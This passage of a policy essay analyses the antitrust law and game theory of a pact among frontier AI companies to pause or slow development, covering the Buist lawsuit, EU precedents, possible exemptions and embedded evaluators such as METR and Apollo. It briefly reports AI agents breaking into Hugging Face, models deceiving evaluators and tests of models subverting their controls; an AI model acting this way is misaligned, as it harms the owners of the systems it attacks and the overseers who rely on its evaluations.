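Felstead warns that the features that make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement. Plaintiffs can read the terms in a written commitment. Notices of failed tests show that the companies communicated, inspections show that each expected the others to comply, and penalties show that they considered themselves bound. Companies in a price cartel face the same payoffs as companies in the AI race, where each does best by cheating while the others keep their word. Cartels therefore also need monitoring and punishment, and antitrust lawyers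 know to look for both. If the AI companies remove these features to reduce the legal risk, each again risks the payoff of 0.

Vagueness is still not a good legal strategy. Proof of an agreement decides the case only if the restraint is per se illegal. Under the rule of reason, clear terms can help the defence, because they let the companies show that the pause covers only certain models, ends when the models are safe and leaves prices alone. An informal understanding between chief executives would be harder to defend and less likely to hold.

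Pacts that stop nobody's work also carry some legal risk. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warns that the project may breach section 1 because participants share information and other organisations are left out. This risk seems much smaller than the one facing a pause. Fixing software flaws together takes no product off the market, so the companies could at least explain the benefits to a judge.

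### The subscribers' lawsuit

*Buist v. Anthropic PBC* directly tests these rules. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

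The plaintiffs say that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer, and the endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day as the acceptance. They trace the coordination back to the July employee statement. They argue that rivals agreeing to progress more slowly than they would under competition harms subscribers, who get less for their money.

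According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own accountability with collective restraint, but not to any company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

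Stan found that the complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs emphasize a sequence of three statements. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows that the companies understood the risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

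Public statements like these can amount to an agreement. Section 1 doesn't require secrecy, and under *Interstate Circuit* an open invitation can be enough if competitors act on it. But the September endorsements contain very little to act on, since nobody named a rate of progress, a start date or a model to delay. A company that says a rival is right about a danger hasn't promised to do anything, and it would be hard to say what conduct would breach the supposed deal. Altman's remark is also ambiguous. The work he didn't want to delay was "providing this confidence", which could mean evaluations and standards that slow nobody down.

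The request for a waiver is weak evidence of an existing agreement, because companies ask for permission before acting at least as often as after. Lehane's confirmation is stronger evidence, because it shows that three of the competitors were in contact before the essay appeared. The phone subscribers in *Twombly* could not show such contact between their phone companies. But OpenAI was describing work on a joint standards body, and a discussion of standards need not include a promise to slow down. Musk's company, SpaceXAI, was not part of that work, so the case against it seems weakest.

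Proving harm may be the plaintiffs' hardest problem. They sued six days after the essay appeared, which is hardly long enough for a subscription to lose measurable value. To collect damages, they must show an actual loss by comparing today's models with the ones the companies would have built without a pact. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, so that request looks more promising. The press does not seem to have reported a ruling by early December 2026. If the judge finds the complaint sufficient under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and development plans, which would be far more informative than the public statements.

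### Washing machines and car exhausts

European law gives companies more room to justify a pact. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, specifically including those that limit production or technical development. But any agreement can in principle qualify for an exception if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Two European Commission decisions show how this works when companies limit a product that affects the public.

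In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement by CECED, the association of European household appliance makers. Its members, who made nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe, had agreed to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient ones. The Commission found that this restricted competition, because customers lost the cheaper machines and some manufacturers had to change their production. It still approved the agreement because buyers of the more efficient machines would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending on use and local prices. It also estimated that the benefits to society from reduced pollution were more than seven times the extra purchase cost.

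In 2021 the European Commission reached the opposite result with German carmakers. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. They had technology that could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but between 2009 and 2014 they colluded to avoid competing on it, partly by coordinating the size of the AdBlue tanks. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had not fixed prices, but restricting technical development was enough to make their agreement illegal.

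Some of the carmakers' cooperation was harmless. The Commission told them they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss AdBlue's quality and develop dosing software together. Competitors may therefore work together on the same safety device as long as they don't agree to limit how well it performs.

The most useful test these two cases offer for an AI pact is whether a member can be safer than the pact requires without breaking it. The appliance makers could build machines as efficient as they liked, but the carmakers had an understanding that nobody would try too hard. A common release test resembles the washing machine agreement if every company remains free to run tougher tests and advertise the results. It starts to resemble the car cartel if the members also agree not to publish extra tests because these would embarrass the others. For the same reason, the coordinated pausing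 scheme's ban on publishing related research needs care if it also covers safety methods.

A speed limit fits neither decision well. It caps capability, which customers pay for, to raise safety. The appliance makers also removed something that customers wanted, but better machines stayed on sale. If no new model can pass an AI release test, the test works as a ban on new models, even though it is described as a minimum standard. The companies would then have to show that no milder restriction would be enough.

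The US has had similar cases, but no court ruled on their merits. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big US carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Fifty years later the department investigated four carmakers that had each accepted stricter emissions limits in a deal with California, then closed the case without action.

### The cartel objection and its reply

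The economic objection to a pact applies even when the companies act in good faith. If they slow down together, subscribers pay for products that improve less. Prices may also stay higher, because each new model pushes down the price of older ones. Rivals can learn from safety talks when each of them plans to launch, which makes it easier to coordinate on other things. A pause also protects whoever is ahead, particularly if newcomers can't afford the tests. The Trump administration has described the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as digging a moat around their business, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

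The best reply is that the risks of frontier AI are, in Felstead's words, "borne largely by people who are not parties to any transaction". Competition serves customers well when they bear the consequences of what they buy. A subscriber who chooses the fastest-improving model gets the improvement, but nearly all of the added risk of a disaster falls on other people.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a one-year slowdown costs 100 million subscribers $60 each in lost improvements, or $6 billion in total, but lowers the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $500 billion. If everyone's losses count, the slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by at least 1.2 percentage points, because 6 ÷ 500 = 0.012. If only the subscribers' losses count, and the damage falls evenly on 8 billion people, the subscribers' share is one eightieth, or $6.25 billion,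 and the slowdown has to lower the chance by at least 96 points. Subscribers are richer than average and would probably bear more than an even share, which would reduce the 96-point threshold but still leave it far above 1.2.

A US court probably wouldn't do even the narrower calculation, since avoiding a disaster isn't a benefit to competition. The Commission did something like the broader one for washing machines, but its 2023 guidelines are stricter. Under these, benefits to society count only if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the customers in the market, and those customers' share of the benefits must make up for what they lose. Subscribers would certainly be among the people a pause protects, but their share might be too small to make up for their loss.

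The reply is limited because delay also affects people outside the market. If faster AI progress would bring a new medicine a year earlier, a slowdown would harm the health of patients who have never bought a subscription. The reply does show that lost subscription value, the central harm in the *Buist* case, is too narrow a measure to determine whether a pact would do more good than harm, but it doesn't establish that a pact would.

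## Getting legal permission for a pact

Companies that want a stronger pact than antitrust law allows need permission from Congress, through either a new law or a procedure Congress has already created. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but on their own they can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, or reduce triple damages.

Informal encouragement from the government doesn't give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support prices argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval could not have given the scheme immunity. By the same reasoning, the White House accord doesn't protect its signatories from antitrust suits, though it may make the administration reluctant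 to bring one.

### Guidelines and letters from the enforcers

Guidelines offer the weakest protection. From 2000 to 2024, the two agencies had joint guidelines on how they would assess collaborations among competitors. These included "safety zones", where the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research that left at least three independent rival efforts. Felstead doubts that either would help frontier developers. Only two of the five developers could do research together and still leave three rivals, but a pause needs nearly all of them to join. The zones also excluded agreements that were per se illegal.

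The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, now chairs the FTC. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing them. The Justice Department's examples of topics for comment included algorithmic pricing and data sharing, but not AI safety. The agencies extended the comment deadline to 21 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They were still working on the replacement on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not seem to have issued it by early December.

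The comments suggest that new guidelines would help companies share information more than they would help them agree to a pause. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF, a technology think tank, asked the agencies to restore a 1996 safety zone for information sharing in healthcare, and then to widen it to cover data that is aggregated, anonymised or old enough to be harmless. The 1996 zone required data to be more than three months old, a long delay for a warning that a rival's model has escaped from a test. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told the agencies that collaboration in AI can benefit competition. But its test for harm includes whether a collaboration restricts output or suppresses innovation, and a speed limit could fail that test because it is designed to slow innovation.

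Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific arrangement they propose. The department may reply that it has no present intention of challenging the arrangement or that it will challenge it, or it may decline to take a position. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would be valuable for a common test with a fixed procedure, because the companies could show exactly what the department had reviewed. But the department can change its mind, and the letter does not stop other plaintiffs from seeking triple damages. Even if the department approved a pause, which it could in principle do, a private plaintiff could still ask a court to condemn the pause as per se illegal.

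Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought that guidance or review letters would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition, since they lack the expertise and the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it. This is a serious problem for a pause, because an official might approve it on safety grounds that a court would refuse to consider.

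For more modest projects, a request now seems worthwhile. A senior US official said in September that enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

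### The research act and its gap

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers protection that courts must respect. Congress passed the first version in 1984 because the threat of litigation seemed to be discouraging joint research. Members of a joint venture notify the Justice Department and the FTC but don't need their approval. A court must judge the venture under the rule of reason. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they can recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount. For example, if 20 million subscribers each proved a loss of $10, the companies would owe $200 million instead of $600 million.

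The act covers experiments, testing and exchanges of research information. Felstead thinks it would probably cover joint work on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and on shared measures of how robust a model is. The companies should put the arrangement in writing, because the rule-of-reason protection applies to making or performing a contract.

A pause falls outside the act because of what Congress excluded from the definition of a joint venture. Suppose again that A's model fails a test and B has to stop work. One exclusion covers agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a member's products, so B's promise not to release a similar model isn't protected. Another covers most limits on a member's other research, except those needed to protect the venture's secrets, so B's promise to stop training isn't protected either. Congress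 wanted to protect companies that do research together, whereas in a pause each company promises not to do certain research of its own. A pause can still be legal despite these exclusions, but it is subject to the ordinary rules, including triple damages.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes amending the act to cover output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. The companies would then escape automatic condemnation and triple damages, but they could still lose under the rule of reason. The act requires courts to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", and preventing a disaster isn't obviously one of them. Congress would also have to tell courts to count safety as a benefit.

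### An exemption for sharing warnings

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to a narrower activity. Companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption applies to private claims as well as government ones, so companies owe no antitrust damages for this conduct.

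Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers certain exchanges between AI developers. Details of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would probably qualify, since they describe a cyberattack, but evidence that a model deceives its evaluators would fit less well. The act doesn't permit companies to exchange information about "future competitive planning", which would presumably include a plan to delay the next model.

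The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for AI, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. It would exempt exchanges of "information or assistance" meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate a frontier model risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. Felstead thinks the proposal has considerable merit. The Act would let A warn B about a failed test and help B look for the same problem. But it probably wouldn't cover B's promise to stop, because stopping one's own work is hardly an exchange of information and seems hard to describe as "assistance". If Congress wants to exempt pauses, it should list them explicitly in the Act.

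### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Congress has already created a procedure that might cover a pause. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, allows companies to make government-sponsored voluntary agreements. The president, or an agency head acting for the president, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Officials then call the companies together, chair the meetings and keep a transcript. The agreement takes effect only if the sponsoring official certifies that it is necessary and the attorney general finds that an arrangement that restricted competition less would not achieve the purpose. It expires after five years unless the government renews it.

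In return, the companies get a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under state law. A subscriber could still sue, but would lose if the companies proved they had acted within the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

A pause might qualify, because the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and a model that can break into well-defended networks plausibly threatens it. But the government has used section 708 mainly to increase supply, such as of shipping or protective equipment, and a plaintiff could argue that Congress never meant it to help companies produce less. The greater obstacle is political, because the administration would have to sponsor the agreement and has already called the companies' request for an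 exemption moat-digging.

### A law that orders the restraint

The strongest protection is a federal statute that requires a pause or a speed limit, because companies that obey it have made no agreement for a plaintiff to challenge in court. In his November essay, Amodei asks for such a law, with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

The statute has to be specific. If Congress only told the companies to agree on a reasonable pace, their negotiations might still be illegal, because courts are reluctant to infer that Congress meant to set antitrust law aside. Congress should either set the pace itself, give an agency the power to set it, or expressly exempt the negotiations from antitrust law.

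### Asking for a law together

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, competitors may lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. In the 1961 case, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint attempts to influence legislation, whatever the motive. In the 1965 case, it extended the protection to lobbying executive officials. Amodei and Altman can therefore jointly ask Congress for a speed limit that they could not safely agree on between themselves.

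However, the companies can't agree to impose the speed limit themselves while they wait for legislation. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., had together refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They wanted legislation, but the Court held that their boycott was illegal because they were using a restraint of trade to get it. If AI companies agreed to pause until Congress acted, a court could find their pause illegal for the same reason.

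The doctrine also doesn't cover sham lobbying, where companies use the process itself to harass a rival and don't care about the result. It doesn't reliably cover efforts to influence a private standards body either. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a standards association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Court refused them protection, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

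Even when lobbying is protected, a court may let plaintiffs use it as evidence of the purpose of some other agreement, if this would not unfairly prejudice the jury. The companies would be wise to keep a record of what they discussed while drafting a bill, and to avoid discussing when each plans to release its next model.

### The dispute over a narrow waiver

In September, according to the Associated Press, Amodei asked the US government to mediate "or at least enable" discussions between the companies. He thought the government did not need to take part but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Stan reports that the plaintiffs in the subscribers' class action reply that no waiver exists and that no agency has compelled the companies to act as they did.

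Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant an antitrust exemption to "the most powerful companies in the history of the world", because they could collude and stifle competition. Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more regulation while also seeking exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that other senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before the September dispute.

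Part of the disagreement is about how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei described a waiver for conversations. By October, Law360 was reporting that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Hawley's objection is much stronger against the broad exemption than against a waiver that lets engineers compare failed tests, because companies that can jointly decide how fast to improve their products have a great deal of power over their customers.

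But the narrow version, a waiver only for talking, may not achieve much. Companies can probably already discuss dangerous capabilities if they leave out prices and release plans. If they agree on a slowdown, the waiver might not protect them when they carry it out. It would mainly reassure cautious lawyers and make it harder for plaintiffs to use the talks as evidence.

Ferguson's suspicion is fair but not conclusive. A company can sincerely want a law and also want protection until one passes. But an exemption could reduce the pressure on Congress to pass one. The companies could answer him by proposing an exemption that expires on a fixed date, whether or not Congress has passed a law by then.

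### Conditions on an exemption

An end date is one of several conditions that would make it harder for companies to use an exemption as cover for a cartel. Felstead's proposed amendment to the research act would limit pauses to specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and require a process that is transparent, reviewable and limited in time. If Congress fixed the triggers in advance, companies could not call a pause because sales were poor. They could still choose a test that the leader's models pass and its rivals' models fail, so someone independent should set the threshold.

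The companies would have to publish what triggers a pause and what ends it, which would let customers and smaller developers object before a pause affects them. They could withhold technical details that would help an attacker.

An exemption with an end date might not be renewed in time. Congress gave the 2015 cybersecurity act ten years, let it lapse in autumn 2025, and at first revived it for only a few months. If an AI exemption lapsed during a pause, the companies would have to choose between resuming dangerous work and risking a lawsuit. Congress could avoid this by letting the exemption keep covering any pause already under way, up to a fixed limit.

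A government observer could stop a safety meeting from turning into a discussion of prices or launches. Section 708 is a useful model because an official chairs the meetings held under it and keeps a transcript. The observer would need the power to end the meeting and enough technical knowledge to recognise a bogus safety argument.

The table gives the least protection that each restraint seems to need under US law.

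| Restraint | Least protection needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | None, if the reports leave out prices and product plans | Nobody has to produce less |
| Common tests | None for released models; notice under the research act for unreleased ones | Testers may learn what a rival is about to sell |
| Release conditions | A favourable business review letter, if most models can pass and members may set stricter tests; otherwise a new exemption | The research act doesn't cover limits on members' sales |
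| A pause after a failed test | A section 708 agreement, or a new exemption that expressly covers pauses | One company's failure stops its rivals' work |
| A limit on the speed of progress | A statute that orders it | It restricts even models that pass every test |

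## Making a pact hold

An antitrust exemption would protect a pact's members from lawsuits, but it wouldn't give them a reason to keep their word. Most of AI companies' safety promises appear in company policies, blog posts and pledges to governments, and a rival could hardly sue over them. A company tempted to break such a promise has to weigh the gain against how rivals, staff and customers would react, and its decision depends largely on how soon they would find out.

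### How soon rivals must catch a cheat

The payoffs in the table for companies A and B can be treated as monthly. Each company gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a company that races while the other holds back gets 5. If A secretly resumed development, and B found out after *k* months and then raced for good, A would get 5 a month for *k* months and 1 a month from then on. By keeping its word, A would get 3 a month throughout.

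Later months count for less, because A may be impatient and because the race may be over by then. The monthly discount factor, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1 that captures both. A payoff one month away is worth *d* times the same payoff today. A payoff of 1 every month, starting now, is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*) in total, and if it starts *k* months from now it is worth *d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*). So A's two options are worth:

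- keeping the pact: 3/(1 − *d*)
- cheating: (5 × (1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*)

A does at least as well by keeping the pact if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᵏ, which means

*d*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is A's monthly gain from cheating, and the bottom is the fall in its monthly payoff once B has caught it. If *d* is 0.9, the pact holds when B takes six months to detect cheating (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but fails when B takes seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If racing alone brings 11 instead of 5, the fraction rises to 8/10 and B must detect cheating within two months. The table gives the longest detection delay that still deters cheating.

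| Monthly discount factor | Racing alone brings 5 | Racing alone brings 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 months | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 0.8 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 1 month | No delay is short enough |

If A cares about the future only as long as the race lasts, a discount factor of 0.9 means the race has a 10% chance of ending each month and will last about ten more months on average, which is a shorter horizon than 0.9 may suggest. People who expect AI to take over its own development soon might choose a lower number.

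Suppose instead that a few months' secret lead lets A's models build their successors so fast that B can never catch up. A's payoff then never falls from 5 to 1, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it. Even if B can still respond, cheating is worthwhile when the prize is large enough. With *d* at 0.9, a prize above 21 a month is enough, even when B finds out after a single month. A pact for this kind of race needs someone who can spot a breach before the lead becomes decisive, or a penalty that doesn't depend on rivals catching up.

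A fixed end date also weakens a pact. If everyone knows it ends in December, nobody can retaliate afterwards, so each member has a reason to cheat in December. Members can foresee this, so they have less reason to hold back in November, and so on back to the start. People in experiments usually cooperate for longer than this reasoning predicts, but cooperation tends to collapse near the end. This is a problem for companies seeking an antitrust exemption, because an expiry date reassures Congress.

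The threat to race forever is also less credible than the formula assumes. Racing would lower B's own payoff from 3 to 1, so even after B catches A cheating, both companies would prefer to restore the pact. If A expects to be forgiven, it has less to fear. The threat also means that a single false alarm would end a pact that both companies had kept. A milder response, such as racing for a few months and then returning to the pact, makes mistakes less harmful but deters cheating less.

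### The record of earlier promises

A bad reputation can hurt a company even when its rivals do nothing to punish it. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, but it is plausible because the companies compete for the same researchers. This pressure works only for practices that candidates can see.

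The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 relied almost entirely on reputation. Seven companies signed in July and eight in September, and Apple joined in 2024. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, never did. The commitments set no penalties, and nobody had the job of checking compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies using what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple came last at 13%.

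| Promise | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% on average | 84% among the eight companies that make such models; most of the others scored without doing anything |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 of 16 companies | Seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shares information on risks |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average | Eight companies scored zero |
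| Protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would copy | 17% on average | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Sharing information with government | 2 of 16 companies | OpenAI and Anthropic |

Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped sales. All 16 reported what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. Membership may have helped, but the companies that joined also had the most safety work to report.

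Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, but only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that says little about how it protects its weights may be protecting them well, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. In places, the scoring was generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Two researchers scored each pair separately and at first agreed on only 76% of them, largely because the commitments were so vague. The study also can't show whether the companies did anything that they wouldn't have done without signing.

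The most useful finding for a pact may be that seventeen months after the first companies signed, outside researchers still couldn't tell whether several of them had kept basic promises. In the repeated game, a company whose compliance others can't check can cheat for as long as it likes.

The commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. The companies, which included all five of today's frontier developers, each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

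Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had frameworks by the February deadline. xAI had only a draft. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date too, and published it in August 2025. Mistral, a French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese one, were among the signatories that had published nothing by the deadline. None of the companies that missed it faced a formal penalty, but the clear date made them easy to identify. Other alleged breaches were harder to settle. In August 2025 some 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety details. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and there was no independent body to resolve the dispute.

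A company that has adopted a safety framework can still rewrite it. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It promised to publish regular risk reports instead.

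Both companies were responding to the payoff of 0 for holding back alone, and a promise that ignored this payoff probably would not have lasted. But when promises are conditional, one company's decision to relax a safeguard can justify another's. If OpenAI relaxes a safeguard because a rival has, Anthropic can cite OpenAI when it relaxes its own, and each can truthfully say that it only followed. A pact could prevent this by requiring consent from the other members or an evaluator before any member changes the pact's terms.

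### The parts of a stronger pact

| Part | What it settles | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise trigger | When members must stop | Each company writes and interprets its own |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether anyone is cheating | At work inside Anthropic; short pilots at OpenAI; at most a pledge elsewhere |
| Notice of breach | How soon rivals find out | Apparently not even a pledge |
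| Penalties by contract | What a cheat loses besides goodwill | Apparently not even a pledge |
| Exit terms | How a member may leave | Apparently not even a pledge |

Companies can honestly disagree about whether a model has set off a trigger. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. METR had extensive private data, so better access alone would not have settled the question. If that threshold had been the trigger for an industry-wide pause, rivals would not have known whether to stop.

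A usable trigger for a pause has to name the test, the score that counts as a failure, and the person who decides doubtful cases. It also needs a default for when a model may have failed but the result is disputed. If companies must pause until an evaluator clears the model, they will sometimes pause unnecessarily. If they may continue until an evaluator confirms the failure, a company can put off the pause by prolonging the dispute.

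The trigger must also cover how companies use a model after training it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that legal thresholds count only the computing power used in training, not what the model uses when it runs. A developer that lets a model reason longer or try a problem many times might get results from 10²⁴ training operations that would otherwise take 10²⁶. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and limiting how models run. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates. A company that is cheating on a pact won't cooperate, so its rivals need someone on site.

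### Evaluators inside the companies

Another reason to put evaluators inside companies is that they can test unfinished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the July breach at Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants this kind of work for itself, but its argument is sound, because one of the models involved was never meant for release.

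Anthropic has gone furthest. Six days after Amodei's September essay, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better.

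Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

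METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed beforehand, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). These terms are a clear improvement on those for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For that review, METR's reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it redacted nothing.

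METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is reasonable in a race, but in a pact those developers are the ones who need reassurance, and they would have to accept METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence. They might do so if METR also worked inside their own companies and they had seen how it operates.

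Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given them. Gyges also doubts that METR could meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. That comparison seems too flattering, because a bank can't remove its examiners.

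But evaluators can help a pact even if they can't stop anything, by shortening *k*, the time it takes rivals to learn of a breach. If Anthropic threw METR out, its rivals would probably hear about it within days and could judge for themselves whether it had broken the pact. Gyges's point about social ties is more worrying here, because an evaluator who hesitates to accuse friends lengthens *k* without anyone noticing.

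Rivals have followed only partly. Altman promised employee-level access in September, and Musk backed the idea too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", to see whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

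Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought this fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for less.

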